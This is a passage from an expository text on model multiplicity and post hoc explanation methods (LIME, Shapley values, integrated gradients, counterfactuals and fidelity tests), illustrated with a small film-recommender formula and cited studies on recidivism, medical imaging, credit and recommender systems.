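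Models with similar accuracy can still agree about most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied data from a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They assembled 78 readable scoring models with similar accuracy. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time, although about 30 percent of people would get a different prediction from at least one of the 78. By their formula, 78 models that are each wrong 35 percent of the time could agree as little as 54 percent of the time. The 78 models in the study agreed far more often because they mostly made the same errors, even though they weighted the inputs differently. Singh and Castillo also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score and that error rates be similar across groups,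 which may have excluded some models that would have disagreed.

### Chance in training and chance in the records

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked for the same problem in medical images. For each combination of five datasets and four network designs, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which at least one copy disagreed with the rest ranged from 1.2 percent, for one design on blood cells, to 50 percent, for another on breast ultrasounds. Even so, any two copies of that second design agreed on about 89 percent of the ultrasounds.

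Whether the copies were "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared overall accuracies, they could distinguish only two copies from the best copy of the same design. They could distinguish many more with a more sensitive test that compared copies image by image. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12 percent of the copies were indistinguishable from the best on this second test. Picking the best copy after seeing the test results exaggerates its lead, but some of the other copies were probably slightly worse.

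They also compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a similar one of 19.5 million. Where the larger network was clearly more accurate, its predictions were also more stable. On retinal scans, for example, accuracy rose from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by about ten percentage points. Overall stability changed little where accuracy barely changed.

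Chance can also affect the training data. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying a loan may still default, and the lender's records show only what happened. If the same loans could be rerun, some outcomes would differ, and the lender would train a different model. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) defines a person's "regret" as the variance of that person's predicted probability across such reruns.

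Researchers cannot observe how past outcomes might have differed, so they simulate alternatives. They train a model, use its probabilities to draw a new outcome for every person, train again on those outcomes, and repeat. For a group of n people with identical records and a true probability p, regret is about p(1 − p)/n, the same as the variance in a row of the small recommender. If p is 0.5, the prediction has a standard deviation of half a percentage point in a group of 10,000 and ten percentage points in a group of 25. Predictions are therefore most arbitrary for people with unusual records, because few others share those records.

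George and colleagues estimated regret for about 13 million American home loans, using a model that predicted whether the borrower would fall 30 days behind. For 98 percent of the loans, the standard deviation was below one percentage point. The other 2 percent amount to about 260,000 loans, and for the worst of them the standard deviation was about 15 points. These estimates assume that the first model's probabilities are roughly right. A model that gave everyone a probability of 0 or 1 would have an estimated regret of zero, even if its predictions were very wrong.

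Different outcomes in the training data can change both a decision tree's questions and the values in its leaves. Cavus (2026) separated the two effects on three financial datasets in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*. Changes in the tree's structure caused 7 to 15 times as much variance as changes within fixed leaves. Requiring more people in each leaf stabilizes the leaf values, but a lender also needs to stabilize the structure, for instance by pruning the tree or averaging many trees.

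### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan's paper first appeared as *Calibrated Chaos*, with a subtitle that called the variance between training runs "harmless and inevitable". Jordan bases the claim that it is harmless on 60,000 copies of a small network, trained to sort pictures into ten categories with only the random seed changed. The copies averaged 94.4 percent accuracy, and the best scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

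To test whether the highest-scoring copies were really better, Jordan split the test pictures into two halves. The quarter of copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead came almost entirely from luck with particular pictures. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, the copies' accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. An engineer who tries many seeds and keeps the one with the best test score therefore gains almost no accuracy on new pictures of the same kind.

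The argument for "inevitable" starts from calibration. Take a yes-or-no task and all the pictures for which a share q of the copies predict yes. Networks trained in the usual way are roughly calibrated, in the sense that about a share q of those pictures really are yes pictures. A copy is wrong if it predicts yes for a no picture or no for a yes picture, which happens at a rate of

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

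Two copies disagree when one predicts yes and the other no, which also happens at a rate of 2q(1 − q). Calibrated copies therefore disagree with each other as often as they make mistakes. Jordan proves that the variance of their test accuracy is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test pictures. With an error rate of 10 percent and 10,000 pictures, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points.

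The variation is inevitable only if the copies are calibrated in this way. Jordan also trained a linear model repeatedly on the same pictures, and its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points because each run reached nearly the same solution.

The variation sometimes affects accuracy too. When Jordan trained the larger version of BERT on a small language task, its underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across training runs, ten times that of the smaller version. The sketches are another exception, so Jordan's reassurance does not extend to the new kinds of data that worried D'Amour and colleagues.

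A single person's result can vary between copies of a model even when their average accuracy is stable. In Jordan's tests, 36.2 percent of the copies classified one picture correctly. If that picture were a patient's scan, the diagnosis would depend on the seed, and it wouldn't help the patient that errors on other people's scans balanced out. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) similarly argues that scores for probability forecasts are meant for comparing forecasters who make many predictions, and that good calibration in the past gives only some reason to trust a single prediction.

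Jordan's results show that no copy was much better than the others, so the patient cannot complain that the hospital chose a bad one. But nothing in the scan explains why the hospital's copy gave one diagnosis when equally good copies gave another, and the patient can fairly object to that. This hardly matters for a film recommendation. For a diagnosis or a parole decision, an institution that knows about the disagreement should not present one copy's output as if the evidence were conclusive.

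### Averaging, abstaining and choosing on purpose

Breiman's remedy was to combine many models into an ensemble. He cited a study of toxic chemicals in which combined logistic regressions were more accurate and more stable than a single one. An ensemble reduces error from variance, but it cannot add information missing from the data. If the service averages the recommender's scores over many seeds, the user who has watched A and B but not C gets a score close to the 0.5 cutoff. That score accurately summarizes the records, but the service still has to decide whether to show the film.

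Another option is to abstain, or give no automatic answer, when the models disagree, usually so that a person can decide. Lockfisch and colleagues tested a strict version, in which a group of two, five or ten copies gave an answer only if all agreed. If 70 percent of copies would diagnose a disease in a certain patient, two single copies would contradict each other 42 percent of the time. Two groups of five would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time, mainly because each group would abstain 83 percent of the time.

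This rule also sends some fairly clear cases to a doctor. If 98 percent of copies agree about a patient, a group of five abstains about 10 percent of the time, and a group of ten about 18 percent. The seed no longer determines the diagnosis, but it may determine whether a doctor looks at the scan. The hospital also has to train and run several models and pay for the extra reviews.

In Lockfisch and colleagues' tests, when the groups gave an answer, it was more often correct. Two groups also agreed more often than two single copies on most datasets, though the exceptions included two network designs on breast ultrasounds. On chest X-rays, some errors remained because every copy made them. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct when all the copies learned from the same flawed data.

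Abstaining where predictions are unstable can also make a system much less useful. On one German credit dataset, Cavus ranked people by regret and dropped the least stable predictions, and the share of positive cases that the model found rose from 92 to 100 percent. On several other datasets, that share fell sharply towards zero as Cavus dropped more people. Cavus regards this fall as an accurate reflection of what the model cannot predict. That may be so, but a lender would still have to find most of the positive cases by other means.

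A team can also use the freedom to choose between models to find one that is fairer or easier to read. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, regard the Rashomon effect as mostly an opportunity. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of the best and found some whose error rates differed by at most 5 points between groups. Such a search may still leave many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues tried to break ties on the COMPAS data by choosing the fairest model, they found 102 models within one percent of the best on fairness as well.

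For the remaining conflicts, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Each score still comes from one readable model, unlike an average. Compared with a typical single model, the policy lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as high-risk from 43 to 28 percent, and raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17 to 31 percent. Among the 1,881 people in the test, that is roughly 200 fewer false alarms and 80 more missed reoffenders. Judging whether this is a good exchange requires weighing justice and public safety, not just accuracy. The policy would make less sense for a cancer test, where using the lowest risk score could leave a patient untreated.

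Sometimes the best remedy is to collect the missing data. George and colleagues added outcomes for the people with the highest regret first, and on two of three datasets this improved the model faster than adding people at random. The streaming service could do the same by showing the new film to ten users who have watched A and B but not C. About eight of them will watch it if f is right, and about two if g is right.

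## How explanation methods account for one prediction

Someone who asks why a service recommended a film wants one prediction explained, not the whole model. For the small recommender, the formula f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB explains both. Nobody can read a large network that way, so researchers have built separate methods that run on a trained model and produce post hoc explanations of individual predictions.

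An explanation of one prediction can be much simpler than the model because it only has to hold for that input and perhaps similar ones. That also means it may not apply to other users, since the effect of A depends on whether they have watched B.

An explanation can also be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, or fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Suppose film C and the new film have the same director. Most users would accept "because you watched C" as the reason for the recommendation, even though the formula doesn't use C. The paper's example is a program that learns by imitating explanations that people wrote. Its explanations may read well, but nothing ensures that they match the model's calculation.

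Four common methods can each explain why the user who has watched all three films scores 0.8. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients are feature attribution methods, which give each input a number for its share in the prediction. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have changed the result.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which finds a simple model that behaves like the complex one near a single input. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model, without access to the model's parameters.

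The first step is to describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or patches of an image. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

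Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits g to K parts. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The explanation is the set of numbers that g assigns to the parts.

For the recommender, the parts are the three films. These give only eight possible histories, so LIME can use them all instead of sampling. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear model is 0.4A + 0.3B, which the service would also get by retraining without the AB term. LIME therefore gives A 0.4, B 0.3 and C 0.

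The answer changes if histories closer to the user's own count for more. Suppose each missing film multiplies a history's weight by r, a number between 0 and 1. The best linear model then gives

A: 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + r)

B: 0.1 + 0.4/(1 + r)

The fraction 1/(1 + r) is the weighted share of histories that include any given film. When r is 1, every history counts equally, and the results are again 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B. When r is 1/3, they are 0.5 and 0.4. As r approaches zero, they approach 0.6 and 0.5, the amounts the score would drop if the user had not watched A or had not watched B, respectively. The method does not determine which value of r is right.

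The limit K also affects the explanation. With equal weights and K set to 1, LIME would assign 0.4 to A and leave out B, although the user would not have got the recommendation without B.

The linear model is also only an approximation. With equal weights, it gives this user 0.7 instead of 0.8. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing people the result, since no linear model will fit if the original model is strongly curved even close to the input. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen parts. For example, a list of patches cannot show that a model labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

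LIME runs the model once for each altered copy. In 2016, an explanation using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Because LIME samples the copies at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction.

LIME can still expose serious faults that an accuracy score does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

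### Shapley values and SHAP

The split of credit between A and B depends on which film comes first. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem of how the players in a cooperative game should share their joint winnings. He averaged each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

In an explanation, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the model's score minus its score on a baseline, a reference input chosen for comparison. If the baseline is an empty history, the difference is 0.7. A adds 0.2 in half of the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. B's value is 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5, and C's is zero.

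The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The factor in the first brackets is the fraction of all input orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the winnings that satisfies four axioms:

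- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two.

The recommender example shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Apart from the constant, f is the sum of three smaller games, 0.2A, 0.1B and 0.4AB. In the first, B and C are dummies, so A gets all 0.2. Likewise, B gets all 0.1 in the second. In the third, A and B are interchangeable and C is a dummy, so A and B get 0.2 each. Adding these up gives A 0.4 and B 0.3. The general proof splits up any game with finitely many players in a similar way.

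*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed Shapley values as a common standard for feature attribution, under the name SHAP. The standard requires consistency, meaning that if a model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall. The shares and the baseline score must also add up to the model's actual score. LIME's answer of 0.7 for this user does not meet this second requirement.

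Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values with the right weights. With three films, the six partial histories get equal weight, and the linear model must match f exactly on the empty history and the full one. This version of LIME is called Kernel SHAP.

Calculating exact values is slow because the number of sets doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs have about a million sets and thirty have about a billion, so Kernel SHAP normally uses a sample of them. The exact calculation can be done faster for decision trees. According to Sarpong and Commey, the TreeSHAP algorithm does it in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 100 leaves each and a depth of 7, that is about five million steps.

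The hardest choice is how to define an absent input. For a film, absence can mean that the user hasn't watched it, but every patient has some blood pressure. A common solution is to average the model's score over other people's values for the missing input. Suppose the service has equal numbers of users in each of the four rows of the recommender's table, so that the average score is 0.35. A user who has watched everything scores 0.45 above this average, of which A accounts for 0.25 and B for 0.20.

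When inputs are correlated, two ways of taking the average can give different shares. Suppose again that A and C always occur together in the service's records. The "interventional" method fills in the missing films from randomly chosen users, even if this separates A from C. C then gets no credit, because f ignores it. The "conditional" method averages only over users who match the films already known. A user known to have watched C must also have watched A, so C gets credit. The shares become 0.117 for A, 0.217 for B and 0.117 for C.

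Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averaging, but their practical methods often assume that inputs are independent, which makes the averaging interventional. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over the two methods. Janzing and colleagues object that conditional averaging confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that interventional averaging runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The interventional method is better for finding out which inputs a model uses, since the conditional method credits a film that the formula doesn't contain. The conditional method is more useful for learning what each fact about a user reveals about the likely score.

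### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, or how fast the output changes as that input increases slightly. Computing it for a neural network takes little computation, so it is a natural starting point for an explanation. But the slope at a single point can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, which suggests that x is irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

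Their solution, integrated gradients, is to move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and average the slope along the way. The attribution for input i is this average multiplied by the distance that the input moves:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. For the recommender with an empty history as the baseline, A and B both equal α along the line. The slope for A is 0.2 + 0.4α, which rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 and averages 0.4. The slope for B rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and averages 0.3. The slope for C is always zero.

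A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. With 20 steps, the recommender's attributions are 0.41 and 0.31, which add up to 0.72 instead of 0.7. With a single step, they are 0.6 and 0.5, which are the slopes at the user's own history.

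For large inputs, integrated gradients take far less computation than Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so adding the pixels one at a time in just one of the possible orders takes 10,000 runs of the network. But integrated gradients only work for models whose output changes smoothly enough to have useful slopes, which rules out decision trees because their output changes in jumps.

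Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the second value is larger than the first, so raising it doesn't change the output, and integrated gradients give all the credit to the first. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

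The straight line also passes through inputs that may be impossible, such as a history in which the user has half-watched every film. Suppose the service replaces AB in its formula with AB². Every real user gets the same score as before, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and Shapley values with the empty baseline don't change either. But integrated gradients now give A 0.33 and B 0.37, so B appears to matter more. This happens because the two formulas differ for values between 0 and 1, which no real user has.

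Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores close to zero, such as a black image. But a pixel that is also black in the photograph matches the baseline, so its attribution is zero. If a network recognised a black cat by its colour, the attributions would not show it.

Integrated gradients has its own axioms, including implementation invariance, which requires two networks that give the same output for every possible input to receive the same attributions. The original paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They provide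 four other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies within a given class of methods. These results give the method a firmer mathematical basis, but people still have to decide whether the axioms suit their purpose.

Integrated gradients have helped engineers find mistakes. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that, in a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

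### Counterfactual explanations

A borrower who is refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to their score than about what would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling the borrower, for example, that they were refused with an income of £30,000 but would have got the loan with £45,000.

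Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. The computer keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, and it repeats the search from several random starting points in case it gets stuck. This requires running the model many times, but the person receiving the explanation doesn't need to know how the model works.

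In the recommender, the user who has watched all three films would score 0.2 without A and 0.3 without B. Removing either one alone stops the recommendation, while removing C has no effect. There are therefore two equally small counterfactuals, and an explanation that gives only one is true but incomplete. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. They also warn that a person's race may have played a part in a decision even if the counterfactual doesn't mention it.

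The choice of d determines which changes count as small. Suppose the search treats the films as quantities and looks for a score of exactly 0.5. If d adds up the changes, the nearest solution is to have watched only half of A. If d adds up their squares, spreading the change out gives a smaller total, and the nearest solution is to have watched about 35 percent less of A and 25 percent less of B. The service could not record either history.

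Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared distance, the search changed these to a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they instead divided each change by that input's typical spread and added up the absolute values, the search lowered the exam score to 34 and left the grades the same. The first searches also produced meaningless fractions for race. Once the researchers allowed only the two recorded values, the counterfactuals for both black students in the example changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

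Their preferred measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. This fails for most films because fewer than half of all users have watched them, so the median and the deviation are both 0 and the distance formula divides by zero. Counting the films that change would be simpler and avoid this problem.

European Union law now gives some weight to explanations of this kind. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court found that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the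 procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but a national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it is unlikely to cover a film recommendation.

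### Why the answers differ

The methods give several different accounts of the same score of 0.8.

| Method and comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, empty history | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, empty history | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| LIME, all histories weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| LIME, nearly all weight close to the user | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values, average user | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
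| Shapley values or integrated gradients, only B watched | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | removing it is enough | removing it is enough | no effect |

All of these are calculated correctly. They differ because they compare the user with different people and treat the 0.4 that A and B produce together in different ways.

Against an empty history, there is 0.7 to explain, and the 0.4 that depends on both films is divided equally between them. LIME with a narrow focus describes what happens when one film is missing. Removing either film removes the whole 0.4, so LIME counts it in full for both, and the two numbers add up to 1.1, which is more than the score itself. If the baseline is someone who has already watched B, then B cannot explain any of the difference between the two people's scores. That difference is 0.6, all of it due to A.

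A user might want any of these. Someone who wonders why a new subscriber doesn't get the same recommendation needs an empty history as the baseline. Someone comparing themselves with a friend who has watched B but not A needs the friend's history as the baseline. Someone who wants the recommendation to stop needs the counterfactual. "A contributed 0.4" is incomplete without the comparison used, so Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs and similar choices whenever they publish attributions.

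### What the axioms do not guarantee

Shapley's axioms guarantee a consistent division of the score. Readers can easily infer more than that from the result, partly because words such as "contribution" sound causal.

Shapley values describe how the model uses its inputs, not what causes the outcome. A's value of 0.4 is not evidence that watching A makes people want to watch the new film, since both films may appeal to admirers of the same actor. In the pneumonia model, a correct Shapley value for asthma could be negative, because the model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. A doctor who took that value as a medical finding would conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

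An input with a large share is not necessarily a good one to change, either. A has a larger Shapley value than B, but removing either one stops the recommendation. Subtracting B's share from the score gives 0.5, but the true score without B is 0.3. In a loan decision, the largest share may belong to the applicant's age, which they cannot change. Counterfactuals are closer to advice, but they also have limits. Wachter and colleagues also applied their method to a diabetes model, and one woman's counterfactual was a different insulin level. Their search treats each input as independent, so it does not show how to change her insulin level, what else would change with it, or whether the change would make her healthier.

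Shapley values also do not describe the steps of the calculation. A function f has the same Shapley values whether it is written as a formula, a decision tree or a network. This is an advantage for a user, who has no reason to care how the service is coded, but a serious limitation for an engineer looking for a faulty component. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

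### Testing fidelity

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare an attribution with, so they test it by changing the inputs and tracking the model's score. In a deletion test, they remove inputs one at a time, from the largest attribution to the smallest. If the explanation is right, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a baseline and adds the inputs back in the same order.

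For the user who has watched all three films, deleting A and then B lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. An explanation that put C first would do badly, since deleting C leaves the score at 0.8. But the test uses only the order of the inputs, so it gives the same result for attributions of 0.4 and 0.3 as for 0.6 and 0.5.

A stricter test compares the size of each predicted fall with the actual one. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this kind, called infidelity, which averages the squared difference over many deletions. The two attributions predict the following:

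| Films deleted | Actual fall | Predicted by 0.4 and 0.3 | Predicted by 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The second attribution scores perfectly if the test deletes one film at a time, and the first does if it deletes both together, so the test's design determines which explanation scores better. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) criticize deletion-style tests in general for the same reason in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They argue that, with a suitable choice of deletions, such a test can reproduce LIME or SHAP exactly and give that method a perfect score.

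Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs. A photograph with a grey square over the dog's head is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange and not because the head was important. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that separated faults in the explanation from faults in the model or effects of altering the data. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients can have the same problem, since they also run the model on artificial inputs.

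Some explanation methods rely on artificial inputs, which a dishonest developer could exploit. A lender's model might use race for real applicants but switch to a harmless rule whenever the input looks artificial. The explanation would then mostly reflect the harmless rule.

One remedy is to retrain the model. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), described by Sarpong and Commey, researchers delete the supposedly important inputs from all the data, train a new model, and check whether its accuracy falls further than after random deletions. The new model is therefore tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. But training a model for every test takes a lot of computation, and the new model is not the one that needed explaining. If inputs A and C always occur together, a model retrained without A will use C instead. Accuracy won't fall, so A will seem unimportant even though the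 original model used A and ignored C.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that uses only real records. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, finds the records most similar to the case on those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case. Suppose the recommender's users are spread evenly over the four rows and C is unrelated to A and B. Every user who has watched both A and B gets the recommendation, so an explanation naming those two films passes. But only a quarter of users who have watched C get it, so an explanation naming C alone fails.

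In their experiments, AXE detected every attempt to hide a model's use of a protected attribute with the trick described above. However, it gives high scores to explanations that name inputs that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. If A and C always occur together, an explanation naming B and C scores as well as one naming A and B. Rawal and colleagues consider it right to ignore how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. But only that behaviour distinguishes a model using A from one using C, and it matters as soon as a real user watches one film without the other.

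Other tests are designed to catch clear failures. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the explanations changed. Sarpong and Commey report that the heat maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, looked much the same afterwards, so they could not have revealed much about what the network had learned. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

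Researchers can also create a test case in which they know what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues added artificial clue words to training texts, confirmed that the model relied on them, and checked whether each method ranked those words near the top. This measures fidelity directly, but only for the kind of shortcut that the researchers planted.

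## Explaining a single recommendation

A lender can decide on an applicant by comparing the applicant's score with a cutoff. A film service usually scores every film in its catalogue for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones, so whether a user sees a film depends on the other films' scores as well as its own.

Suppose the small recommender also scores a rival film, using the formula 0.9 − 0.3C, perhaps because people who have watched C have usually had enough of films like it. For a user who has watched A, B and C, the new film scores 0.8 and the rival 0.6, so the new film comes first. If the user hadn't watched C, the rival would score 0.9 and come first instead. So "because you watched C" correctly explains why the new film is at the top, even though C doesn't appear in that film's formula.

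For a user who has never seen C, the rival ranks first because C is missing from the user's history. Most films are missing from a real user's history. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a version of MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings, in which the average user had records for 95 of 3,381 films. A film's absence is hard to interpret because the user may dislike the film or may never have heard of it.

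### "Because you watched"

Some recommendations can be explained by the calculation that produced them. An item-based neighbour recommender scores a film by adding up its similarity to each film in the user's history. One common measure of similarity divides the number of people who watched both films by the square root of the product of their audience sizes. If 100 people watched A, 64 watched the new film and 40 watched both, the similarity is 40/√(100 × 64) = 0.5. If the new film's similarity to B is 0.3, it scores 0.8 for someone who has watched A and B. The explanation "because you watched A" refers to the film that contributed most of that score. A user-based version looks for people with similar histories, so the explanation can be that several of them liked the film.

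Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018) write in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions* that these recommenders are generally less accurate than matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film. To get a score, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A user with (1.2, 0.5) and a film with (0.5, 0.4) give a score of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

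The user's films influenced the user's two numbers during training, together with everyone else's records, but the films do not appear in that sum. Nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. An engineer could double every user's first number and halve every film's first number without changing any score.

The numbers also depend on the random seed. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained three kinds of matrix factorisation ten times each, changing only the seed. The average overlap between two top-ten lists was 0.60 to 0.78 on MovieLens 1M and 0.05 to 0.28 on BookCrossing, a collection of book ratings. At an overlap of 0.05, two lists typically share about one book. Training seldom updates the numbers for an unpopular item, so they keep much of their random starting values. An explanation that two books are similar because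 their learned numbers are close may therefore change when the service retrains the model.

To make recommendations more stable, Gabbolini and colleagues built each item's numbers partly from those of similar items, and did the same for users. On average, less than 25 percent of the recommended items then changed with the random seed, compared with more than 50 percent before.

### What one rating did

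Cheng and colleagues wanted to give matrix factorisation the explanations that neighbour recommenders provide. They asked how a predicted rating would have changed if one of the user's earlier ratings had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each rating in turn would take far too long, so they estimated the change with an influence function:

change ≈ (1/n) × ∇g · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

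Here n is the number of ratings, and ∇L(z) measures how much the loss on the rating z changes with each parameter. H measures how tightly the data as a whole constrain the parameters, and ∇g measures how much the prediction changes with each parameter.

For example, if a model has a single parameter θ and predicts the average of all ratings, the formula with loss (θ − y)² reduces to (θ − y)/n. If 100 ratings average 4, the estimated effect of removing a rating of 5 is to change the prediction by −0.01, and the exact change is −0.0101. With only four ratings and the same average, the estimate is −0.25 and the exact change is −0.33. The approximation is most accurate when no single rating has much effect on the prediction.

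Their method, FIA (Fast Influence Analysis), uses the fact that a prediction from matrix factorisation depends only on the numbers for one user and one film. Only ratings by that user or of that film affect those numbers directly, so FIA ignores all others. On MovieLens 1M, this cut the time to analyse one prediction from between three and eight minutes to less than two seconds. To check the estimates, Cheng and colleagues removed the most influential rating for each of 100 predictions and retrained the model. The estimated and actual changes correlated at 0.98 for matrix factorisation and 0.92 for a neural recommender. They tested only the largest influences, and averaged several retrainings, because randomness in retraining would have hidden smaller ones.

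In one example, the model predicted that a user with 53 ratings would give *The Lion King* 4.04 out of 5, and FIA listed the six most influential ratings. The user's 3 for *A Close Shave* ranked first, and removing it would have raised the prediction by 0.036. Four of the six ratings lowered the prediction, while the user's 5s for *Dumbo* and *The Last Days of Disco* raised it. The explanation "Because you watched *A Close Shave*" would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong, even though it would sound sensible because both films are animated. The effects are also tiny, so no single rating comes close to explaining the 4.04.

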